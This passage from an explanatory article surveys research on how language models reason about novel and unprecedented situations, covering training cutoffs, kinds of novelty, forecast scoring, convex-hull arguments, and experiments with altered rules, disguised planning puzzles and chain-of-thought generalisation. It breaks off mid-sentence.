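# How language models reason about novel and unprecedented situations

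## What makes a situation new to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for each word that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of a model's information about the world comes from text that existed when it was built, and that text describes the past. But people also ask it about the future, including things that have never happened, such as how a war between two nuclear powers would unfold or what an economy would look like if machines did most of the office work.

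Researchers in machine learning, forecasting and security studies have studied how well language models answer questions about new situations. Their results are mixed, partly because they differ in what they mean by "new". The term "reasoning" is also loose. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines human reasoning as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge, and leaves open whether models reason the same way. Because the models' inner workings remain largely opaque, researchers mostly judge the reasoning by the output.

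### How a model is made

Training begins with prediction. The program receives a stretch of text, assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then adjusts its internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over a text of T tokens the quantity it reduces is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

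A model receives a penalty of 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. The formula has no term for truth or the future, so a model learns about either only because doing so helps it predict text.

Post-training follows, using human ratings of answers or automatic rewards for correct results to make some kinds of reply more likely than others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets to acquire language, then gave it substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. It describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Because the mix is proprietary, outsiders cannot search it to see whether a question is new to the model.

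A language model's training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, puts the cutoff at June 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives earlier cutoffs for older models, January 2026 for Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and warns that a model may not have accurate information about later events. Coverage of the last weeks before a cutoff is also thin, because people go on writing about any given month for years.

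Chain of thought and retrieval can both change how a trained model handles a question. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model uses the steps it has already written to compute the next one, so a long problem becomes a series of short ones. In recent Claude models, the amount of this text varies with the question, a feature Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In retrieval, software finds documents or search results and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Retrieval can give a model information from after its training cutoff, but only if someone has already written it down. Testing a model with a search engine therefore measures something different from testing it without one.

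### New in what respect?

Researchers call input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the examples in a model's training data. The term comes from settings where the difference is easier to describe. For example, a researcher who trains a program on photographs of animals in daylight and tests it on photographs taken at night can describe exactly how the two sets differ. Language doesn't allow such a clear comparison, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining the distribution of natural language.

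Language models are trained in stages, and an input can be familiar from one stage but new to another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling an input out-of-distribution only relative to a named stage, when it is unlikely under that stage's data. The paper's example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which the initial training on text may have covered well but the later training on instructions never included. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, and giving it more facts about programming will not help.

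Experimenters can sometimes guarantee that a situation is new to a model. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then put typos into a chosen share of the words. This made the text new to the model in one easily identified way, and the researchers controlled how many typos there were.

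Without access to a commercial model's training data, nobody can check whether a situation appeared in it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers and repeatedly found that, without the training data, it is hard to tell whether a large model's success reflects generalisation at all. Even a made-up word in a test may have appeared somewhere in the training text. *OODBench* (2026) reports the same problem for models that handle images as well as text. Access to the data would only partly solve the problem, because a sentence can be absent word for word from a training corpus while its meaning appears there many times. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore argues for counting an output as novel only if it does not reproduce the training data in meaning.

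*Contextures* (2025) distinguishes inputs that the training distribution does not cover from inputs that are merely rare in it. It studies only the rare ones, on the ground that a very large training set is unlikely to have missed anything. That assumption seems fair for topics and turns of phrase, but it cannot hold for facts that came into being after the training cutoff. A retrospective on the essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, written by the same author 18 months later, reports that there was still "no good account of what counts as in- and out-of-distribution" for these models. Without such an account, calling a situation new is useful only if we specify what is new about it: its rules, its combination of parts, its length, its date or its outcome.

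### Five kinds of novelty

The mildest case is a new combination of familiar parts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates this by training a model on the string A P P L and then giving it P A L P, which has the same letters in another order. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses simple operations such as reverse, rotate and deduplicate. It left one operation out of every multi-step training example, so that operation appeared only by itself. Models trained with the steps written out could still use the missing operation in nine-step sequences with high accuracy, while models without written steps did poorly.

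A familiar task can also come with changed rules. In ordinary arithmetic 14 + 15 is 29; in base nine, where the digits stop at 8, it is 30. Every symbol in the question is commonplace, and habit supplies the wrong answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the notation that separates this from unfamiliar input. They split the probability of an input x together with its correct output y into two factors:

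$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

An odd dialect or an obscure topic changes p(x), the mix of inputs. Switching to base nine arithmetic changes p(y|x), the right answer to a given input, even though the inputs still look normal. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example of this second kind of change from outside the laboratory, a word that signaled a negative opinion until it became slang for praise.

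A model asked to work in base nine is told the rule. An environment whose rules the model must discover seems harder. In a computer game without instructions, for example, the model can learn what a key does only by pressing it and observing what happens, because that information is in neither the training text nor the question.

An event after a model's training cutoff may be of a familiar kind. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's training text ends in June, more than two months before the news reports of its own launch. Companies release models often, so it was easy to guess that a new one would appear in the autumn of 2026. The model lacks the details of the release, which retrieval can supply.

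Last, an outcome may have no precedent, meaning that the historical record contains nothing of its kind or nothing on its scale. In July 1945, the use of an atomic bomb on a city was such an outcome. A forecaster could have looked up earlier air raids, but would have had to decide how far they applied. Whether an outcome had a precedent is separate from whether it happened after a model's training text ends. Any current model was trained on a great deal of text about Hiroshima, so asking it what an atomic bomb would do tests memory. Testing foresight would require a model whose training text ends before August 1945.

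Real questions mix these kinds of novelty. Wang and colleagues describe a doctor asking about a new drug in a patient group that nobody has studied, where both the facts and the population are unfamiliar. The remedies also differ by kind. Retrieval helps with a question about yesterday's news but not with a twenty-digit multiplication, which calls for a calculator.

### Known odds, unknown odds and the unknowable future

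The kinds of novelty described so far depend on one model's training, so a case that is new to that model may be familiar to a model with a later cutoff or to a person who has read the right book. An unknowable future is different because nobody could predict the outcome from present evidence better than by a rough guess. For example, nobody can say who will lead the French government in 2090, even though the question is of a familiar kind. The base-nine sum may be unfamiliar, but it has exactly one right answer, so a model that gets it wrong has shown a weakness. Being unable to name the French leader is not a weakness, although confidently naming somebody would be.

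Economists have an older vocabulary for this. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three grounds for a probability. Some probabilities follow from general principles, as with a fair die. Others come from counting, as when an insurer tallies fires among similar buildings. The rest are estimates made with no valid basis for sorting cases into a class. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer does calculations, but the result is still a judgement about one factory in one market, with too few similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, and "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

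No one can give odds on who will lead France in 2090, so that question is unknowable in the sense that matters here. A coin toss is not, because its odds are exact and a forecaster who gives them has made a perfect forecast, even though the result is open.

Knight did not think the line was sharp. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, and that one can always form a class by defining similarity loosely enough. One could, for example, count how many factory extensions have succeeded. He also noticed that one can form a class from a single person's judgements across all sorts of situations, and see how often that person is right. Most of the evidence on forecasting depends on this second kind of class.

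### Scoring a probability

Meteorologists turned that idea into arithmetic. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt a weather forecaster to announce something other than what he believed. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original scale runs to 2, so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

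In his own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who says 30% every time is off by 0.7 on the wet occasions and by 0.3 on the dry ones, so the score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. The real forecaster, who varied his probabilities, scored 0.095 on the same scale.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated even if he can't tell which days will be wet. A language model can also be well calibrated just by repeating how often similar events usually happen, and that information isn't available when a case has no precedent.

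If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term is zero when f equals p, which is why the score rewards honesty. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and doesn't depend on the forecast.

### The fewer the precedents, the less there is to score

The same algebra shows why errors in a model's probabilities are hard to detect, a problem throughout this subject. Suppose the right probability is 70% and a model says 80%. The error worsens its score by 0.01 per question on average, while the score on a single question varies by 0.6 depending on the outcome. Telling that model apart from one that correctly says 70% takes over 300 independent questions for the gap in their scores to reach two standard errors. Rare events make the comparison harder. If one model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in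 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, their estimates differ tenfold, but a hundred comparable cases without a disaster would not be surprising under either.

An unprecedented event has no comparable cases, and there will be only one even if it happens. Knight's solution was to score the judge on many other questions, but those are questions that resolve often and soon, such as elections, prices and interest-rate decisions. Applying a model's record on them to a situation unlike any of them assumes that its skill generalises, which is the point in doubt.

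What each kind of evidence can measure depends on where its correct answers come from. Theoretical arguments don't need correct answers. They can establish what follows from certain assumptions, such as that a model can only work inside the region its training examples span (their "convex hull"), but experiments must still show whether real models satisfy those assumptions. Controlled tests use answers that the experimenter worked out in advance. They can measure accuracy on new combinations, altered rules and rules the model has to discover, over as many trials as the budget allows, but they provide little evidence about how models reason about a future whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

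A fixed training cutoff lets researchers ask a model about events that they know about but its training text does not cover. They can also test it on major historical upheavals, though only those that actually occurred, by using an old-text model, whose training text stops at a chosen historical date. Audits of deployed chatbots measure whether a user who asks about something recent or unanswerable gets a correct statement, an admission of ignorance or a made-up answer. Forecasting tournaments produce calibration and Brier scores on questions that were still unresolved when the model answered, most of which resolve within months.

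Simulated wars and crises have no true outcome to compare a model's choices with, but they can show what the model chooses and whether rewording the scenario changes its choice. Studies of people who plan with these models measure changes in the plans and in the planners' judgement, usually long before the period they are planning for.

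## Arguments about whether text-trained models can reason beyond their data

One sceptical argument is that training corrects a model only where there is text to compare its predictions with. Because no such text exists for unprecedented situations, the argument goes, nothing in training makes the model's answers about them correct. If this argument worked, it would settle the question without any testing.

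The conclusion could mean only that those answers aren't guaranteed to be right, which leaves open how often they are. Sceptics usually want to make the stronger claim that the model will fail. To support it, they have to show that nothing else could enable the model to apply what it learned to the new case.

### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make the stronger claim. They argue that a language model cannot reliably do a task beyond its "Novelty Horizon", and they place a task there if it meets any one of three conditions:

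- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training text do not encode.
- It concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training cutoff.

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For single numbers, it is the range from the smallest to the largest. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Software can represent a text as a point by turning it into a list of numbers, as language models do internally.

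The third condition is too broad. A total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and Egypt on 2 August 2027, after the cutoff of every current model, but astronomers worked out its path long ago, so a model could have learned it from its training data. Kimuya and colleagues add that extrapolation fails when the future departs from the historical pattern, which is a much narrower claim. Their definition also treats "beyond the horizon" and "cannot reliably perform" as equivalent, so an experiment has to show that the three conditions coincide with failure.

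Their experiment used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, which they had measured in earlier work. They asked a GPT-5.2 model to write a program that would generate measurements like theirs. The first prompt gave only the nominal voltages and currents, and the second added the full laboratory procedure. In the real circuit, with a 2.5-volt supply, the voltage across the short averaged 0.91 volts and the current 8.5 amperes. The program from the first prompt produced 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and the program from the second produced 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes.

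The first prompt never mentions the diodes, so an engineer could not have reproduced their effect from it either. The second failure is harder to excuse because the model had the procedure and still got the voltage wrong by a factor of 17.

The paper relies most on a different result. In the generated data, the recorded resistance equals voltage divided by current to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while in the measured data the gap is about 0.006 ohms. The paper treats this as proof that the model did not generate voltage and current as independent measurements. But its appendix describes the first program as adding separate random noise to the voltage and the current, then dividing one by the other to get the resistance. That calculation makes the gap zero apart from rounding, whoever wrote the program. The paper also wrongly describes the real circuit's power as three orders of magnitude below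 the first program's, though its figures, 7.7 and 125 watts, differ by a factor of 16.

Even a clean version of this experiment could not support a conclusion about language models in general, because it covers one class of model and one circuit, with no engineers answering the same prompts for comparison. The authors also assert that the task lies outside the convex hull without calculating the hull. They write in the abstract that models "cannot extrapolate past" the horizon, but in the conclusion they claim only strong limitations under the tested conditions and say they are not claiming that models can never generate novel data. They also want anyone who claims that a model has crossed the horizon to point to a change in its architecture as well as better scores, which would protect the theory from the results most likely to refute it.

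### Why the convex hull cannot mark the limit

The second premise of the sceptical argument places unprecedented situations "where there is no data", and the convex hull of the training data is an attempt to define that phrase exactly. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows why this attempt fails. The paper uses the standard definitions, under which a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

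With one measurement per example, new inputs nearly always fall inside. If a researcher has recorded the heights of 1,000 people, the next person has a 99.8% chance of being neither the tallest nor the shortest. With hundreds of measurements per person, someone needs to be extreme in only one weighted combination of them to fall outside the hull, and there are endlessly many combinations. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues take from earlier mathematics gives the number of examples N needed before new points tend to fall inside:

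$$N>\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

At 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion examples. (The theorem concerns the limit of very large d, so the figure is a rough guide.)

Real data behaves similarly. The researchers took a trained image-recognition network that represents each picture by 512 numbers, and looked at a random selection of those numbers. With 10 of them, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull of about a million training pictures. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. A picture outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside it on all 512, so practically every test picture is a case of extrapolation. Networks of this type still classify new photographs well, so being outside the hull can't be what makes a model fail.

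Others had noticed the difficulty earlier. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data forces a model to extrapolate even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes the hull as a test for extrapolation, but notes that computing it is useless when there are more dimensions than examples.

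These experiments used images, but the geometry doesn't depend on what the numbers represent. Kimuya and colleagues say a token is typically represented in 512 to 8,192 dimensions. Unless text occupies a flat region of far fewer dimensions, their first condition would place almost every prompt beyond the horizon, including the textbook uses of Ohm's law that they place within it. They do not cite Balestriero and colleagues.

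A sceptic can argue that models may cope just outside the convex hull of their training data but fail far from it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classifiers do extrapolate, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". The sceptic's argument is plausible, but it needs a measure of distance and evidence that accuracy falls as the distance grows. Models may also fail inside the hull. An engineer who has tested a motor at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute has data on both sides of 2,000, but the motor may still shake itself apart at that speed.

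### What the data leaves open

The first premise, that training constrains a model only where it has data, is true of the quantity that training reduces. Suppose a program has learned that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. Doubling fits these examples perfectly. So does the formula

$$2x+(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

which gives 14 for x = 4, where doubling gives 8. No score computed on the first three examples can prefer one rule to the other.

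But the model's architecture, its starting parameters and the way each correction changes them also determine which rule the model learns. Researchers call the resulting preference for some solutions over others an implicit bias, and the sceptical argument leaves it out. For one simple task, researchers now have a mathematical answer to the separate question of whether this bias favours rules that hold beyond the data.

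### Learning long problems from short ones

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, not the steps before it. The task uses two chains of numbered points, such as 4→7→2→5 and 1→8→3→6. The input lists all the arrows in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point such as 4, and the model must name the end of that point's chain, here 5. The model may write other numbers first, but the first endpoint it writes counts as its answer, so guessing between the two endpoints succeeds half the time.

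The paper first proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, that no model with a fixed number of layers can always answer in a single step once the chains are long enough, so it has to write intermediate steps. But the reward doesn't determine which steps it writes. A model that mostly moves backwards and only occasionally forward can also score almost perfectly, as long as it stays on the right chain. The data and the reward therefore don't determine the method, just as the three number pairs didn't determine the rule.

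What decides the outcome is how many easy problems the training set contains. If each chain has n points and Q(i) is the probability that a problem starts at the i-th, the *simplicity mass* at distance s is the share of problems that start within s steps of the end:

$$c=\sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1}Q(i)$$

If c is above zero for some fixed small s, training leads the model to follow the arrows. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), each step it writes is a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, from every starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. The proof also requires that the training set contain no problems of intermediate difficulty, a condition the authors believe they could remove. If instead every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from its end, the model barely changes unless the training time is exponential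 in n.

The reason lies in what the reward can reveal. Early in training the model often jumps to an unrelated point, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the probability of at least one jump, the chance of a correct answer is

$$S=(1-h)\,S_{\text{no jump}}+\tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step. It gets through two steps without a jump 81% of the time, but through fifty only about 0.5% of the time. On long problems, h is therefore close to 1 and S close to one half almost regardless of what the model does, so it learns almost nothing from the reward. On short problems, moving forward clearly increases the reward, so training strengthens the rule of following the arrow that leaves the current point. That rule doesn't depend on distance, so it works as well at the fiftieth step as at the second.

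The same pattern appeared when an existing language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained to solve systems of arithmetic equations and tested on problems of difficulty 15. It got 52.9% right after training on only that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on difficulties 1 to 15. Training on difficulties 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although the test problems were harder than any in the training set. Training on very easy problems alone did not work in this experiment, even though the theorem allows a training set made up entirely of short problems.

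This disproves the claim that nothing in training can make answers correct beyond the training examples, but it covers only one kind of novelty. The test problems are longer than the training examples, and the model solves them by applying the same rule more times. The theorem applies to a one-layer model with simplified attention and a slight initial preference for moving forward. The method also needs problems with known answers to reward, which are plentiful in arithmetic but don't exist for a war between nuclear powers. Controlled tests, on small models trained from scratch and on open problems in mathematics, are needed to show how far models cope with changed rules.

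### Reasoning from theories

Unprecedented events often involve new causes, and repeating a known step more times may not help with those. Kimuya and colleagues' second condition reflects this concern. Felin and Holweg (2024) develop the point more fully in *Theory Is All You Need*, arguing that a language model reasons backward from data because it draws on what people have already written. People can also reason forward, by forming a theory of how something might work and using it to decide which experiments to run and which data to collect. A person may reasonably believe something that current data count against, and Felin and Holweg see such beliefs as a source of new knowledge.

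Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. By the start of the twentieth century, many inventors had failed to build a practical flying machine, and prominent scientists, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb, had argued in print that one was a remote prospect. Felin and Holweg argue that a model trained on the text of the time would have made the same prediction. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, worked on each, and flew in December 1903.

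The history supports the argument less than it first appears to. The Wrights started from published tables of lift compiled by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. The text of the period wasn't uniformly hostile either, since it included Lilienthal's reports of successful glides and a book-length survey of flying machines by the engineer Octave Chanute. A language model's output depends on what the user asks, so it does not simply return the majority opinion in its training text. A request to break flight into separate engineering problems might have drawn on Chanute more than on Newcomb. Experiments with an old-text model could help to show whether the response would have been useful.

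The Wright brothers example also has a selection problem. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a theory of flight too, along with government funding, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. People who hold a theory against the evidence are mostly wrong, but the exceptions are better remembered. To show that theory-led reasoning handles novelty better, one would have to count failures like Langley's as well as the successes.

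Felin and Holweg are right, though, that the Wrights could do something a text-only model cannot. They could build a glider and find out.

### Explanations without tests

A model can write something that looks like a theory. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, compare such output with abduction, the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They argue that models have a stochastic core and an abductive appearance, meaning that models generate text by random sampling, but the output often reads as an explanation because the training text contains many explanations.

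In one illustration, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then concludes that the battery is more likely "based on your description", although the user has given no description. The model uses the phrase because people who diagnose faults tend to conclude that way.

Floridi and colleagues also draw on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery, which produces hypotheses, and justification, which tests them. In their view, a language model only produces hypotheses, unless other systems or people test them. They expect problems especially in unusual cases. Given an odd set of symptoms, a model may settle on a common disease and miss the rare one the patient has, and it tends to offer some explanation where a careful person would ask for more information.

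This seems a fair warning about unprecedented situations, where the familiar explanation is the one most likely to mislead, but it is weaker as an argument that models cannot reason. When models match or beat people on reasoning problems, the authors reply that the models may have met similar problems in training. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. The authors also accept that a model could produce the same hypothesis as a person. If so, a difference in how the two arrived at it does not show how often either is right. A model that can run programs or order experiments can also do some of the testing, although no experiment can settle in advance how a nuclear war would go.

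### People learn from the past too

These arguments all apply to people as well as machines. In the eighteenth century David Hume pointed out that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble it, because any such proof would have to assume the resemblance. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed a mathematical counterpart for machine learning, which is that all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen when averaged over every possible rule the world might follow. One method can beat another only if its biases, whether human habits of thought or a network's implicit bias, suit the world it is used in.

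The weak form of the sceptical argument is correct, but it applies equally to people. Newcomb knew physics well and still judged flight wrongly from the evidence available to the Wrights. People do have some advantages over models, since they have bodies and senses, can run experiments, and can notice that something has changed since the last book on the subject. These advantages matter a great deal to someone building a glider. They matter less to an analyst whom a government asks how a war between two nuclear powers would unfold, because the analyst has never seen such a war and, like a model, works largely from documents. A fair test would give the analyst and the model the same documents and the same cutoff date, and compare their answers.

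## Tests with altered rules and unfamiliar tasks

If an experimenter changes one rule of a familiar task, habit and the new rule lead to different answers, and the experimenter knows which is right. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and gave them to GPT-4 and three other models. They call the tasks counterfactual because each assumes a world in which some ordinary condition is false.

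### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

One item is the sum 59 + 37 in base eleven, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and A for ten. In the right-hand column, 9 + 7 makes sixteen, which is one eleven and five more, so the solver writes 5 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 5 + 3 + 1 makes 9. The answer is 95, whereas in base ten it would be 96. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ from the base-ten ones, so a model that always added in base ten would score zero.

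When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base ten, 56.5% in base eleven and 38.6% in base nine. It mostly understood the notation, since it could give the next number in base nine 90% of the time. It also did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, even though those are closer to ten. This suggests that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how often it had seen a base in its training text.

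In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model has to say whether a four-move opening is legal. In ordinary chess, a bishop on f1 can go to e2 once the pawn there has moved. In the altered game, the piece on f1 is a knight, which can't move to e2 from there. GPT-4 judged 87.8% of openings correctly under the ordinary rules but 53.6% under the altered ones, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though it named the new starting squares correctly every time. Half the openings were legal only in the ordinary game and half only in the altered one, so GPT-4 would have scored about 12% if it had kept giving its ordinary answers. Its higher score suggests that it did respond to the swap.

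The task most like a question about an unprecedented event was a set of 81 logic problems with premises rewritten to contradict common sense. GPT-4 answered 98.8% of the original problems correctly and 82.7% of the rewritten ones, despite instructions to use no outside knowledge. In a larger set of problems from the same source, all four models did better when the correct answer agreed with what they took to be true in the real world.

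Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. Their follow-up suggests that the failure was less fundamental than it first looked, because GPT-4 did most of the sums correctly when the prompt included worked examples. Sixteen examples raised its accuracy in base nine from 38.6% to 88.4%, and one example raised its accuracy in base eight from 60.2% to 97.3%. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people would cope with the altered rules if they had enough time, but they did not test any people.

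### A planning puzzle with its words disguised

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and planning puzzles give a better record of what later models can do. Blocksworld is an old exercise in which a robot hand must rearrange blocks into given stacks, moving one block at a time. The model receives a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. For example, the hand can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on B.

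Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of the Blocksworld puzzle but replaces its words. The version in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) changes "stack" to "act3" and "on" to "pred7". Any plan that solves the original also solves the disguised puzzle after translation. A conventional planning program does equally well on both because it never uses the meanings of the words, but a language model can no longer draw on what it has read about blocks.

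Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that no ordinary language model they tested solved even 5% of the disguised problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write long chains of thought, solved 52.8% of them, compared with 97.8% of the plain ones.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) continues the comparison of OpenAI's models, using other planning tasks from a 2023 competition. GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with disguised names, while GPT-5 solved 205 and 152, a drop of about a quarter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a little accuracy on the disguised tasks, but it wrote far more reasoning and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. Familiar words seem to greatly reduce the reasoning such a model needs, though it can usually do the extra reasoning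 when they are missing.

These models also handle long problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites valid plans by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for ordinary Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks.

The best recent evidence on Mystery Blocksworld is an average over several sets of tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 97% of problems across four sets of planning tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld. The four scores had a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the Mystery Blocksworld score cannot have been much below 95%. Other models were less reliable. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside the paper's proposed planning system.

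Part of this progress may come from familiarity. Researchers have published disguised planning puzzles for years, so recent training text probably contains many of them. New random names stop a model from recalling a particular solution, but the model may still have seen the same type of puzzle in training.

### Models whose training data are fully known

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, researchers at Arizona State University trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A P P L becomes N C C Y. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so A P P L becomes P P L A. Each training example applies two operations in turn and shows the intermediate string. For example, F1 followed by F2 turns A P P L into N C C Y and then C C Y N.

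The researchers then tested the models on pairs of operations increasingly different from the training pairs. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole chain matched, including the intermediate string.

| What is new in the test | Example of training pairs | Test pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | 100% |
| The combination | F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
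| One operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Every operation | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |

Even the 0.01% is an accident. On a few strings, such as A N A N, both operations give the same result, here N A N A, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible strings of four letters, or 0.006%. A model that made the same mistake every time would score about what the researchers measured. (The paper's appendix gives 0.1% in one place, which doesn't fit this count.)

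The two zeros at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about reasoning, because "F2" is an arbitrary label. A model trained only on F1 has had no chance to learn what F2 stands for, and a person with the same examples couldn't work it out either.

Failing on a new combination is more serious, because training had covered both operations in both positions. The errors follow a pattern. In one example, the researchers trained a model only on F1 followed by F2 and then asked it to apply F1 twice to H U S P. It wrote the correct intermediate string, U H F C, and then applied F2. The three training pairs in the table also leave out F1 F1, so whenever F1 came first, F2 came second. A model that had learned "after F1, do F2" would have made no mistakes in training, just as a more complicated formula can fit the same three number pairs as doubling.

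Models trained only on four-letter strings also got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong. One of them gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter question.

Adding about 15 examples of the missing kind per 100,000 fixed the failure on new operations, and the model generalised quickly. The paper calls this a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. It's also possible that the model had already learned most of what it needed and the extra examples only ruled out the wrong rule.

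The paper supports its view with a theorem. With probability 1 − δ, a model's average loss on the test satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how far the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the test contains only pairs that were absent from training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. But no loss can exceed B, so the theorem allows every result from perfect accuracy to total failure. A second theorem has success falling exponentially as novelty increases. Its proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

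### A similar experiment with the opposite result

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports far less difficulty with new combinations. The researchers further trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on strings of six symbols and five operations. After training on three-step chains alone, the model solved 99.3% of new three-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones. When trained without written steps, it solved only 5.1% of the nine-step problems.

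In the test where one operation appeared only in single-step examples, accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 66.7% when that operation was duplication to 87.1% when it was reversal. In the letter experiment, accuracy on a new combination of only two steps was 0.01%.

At each written step, Qwen3-4B copied out the current string and the list of remaining operations, so the next step depended only on the previous line. When the researchers removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

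The paper also proves a condition under which such chains should work. If the model writes k tokens at each of T steps, and R_i is its expected loss on step i when the earlier steps are correct, then its loss on the whole task satisfies

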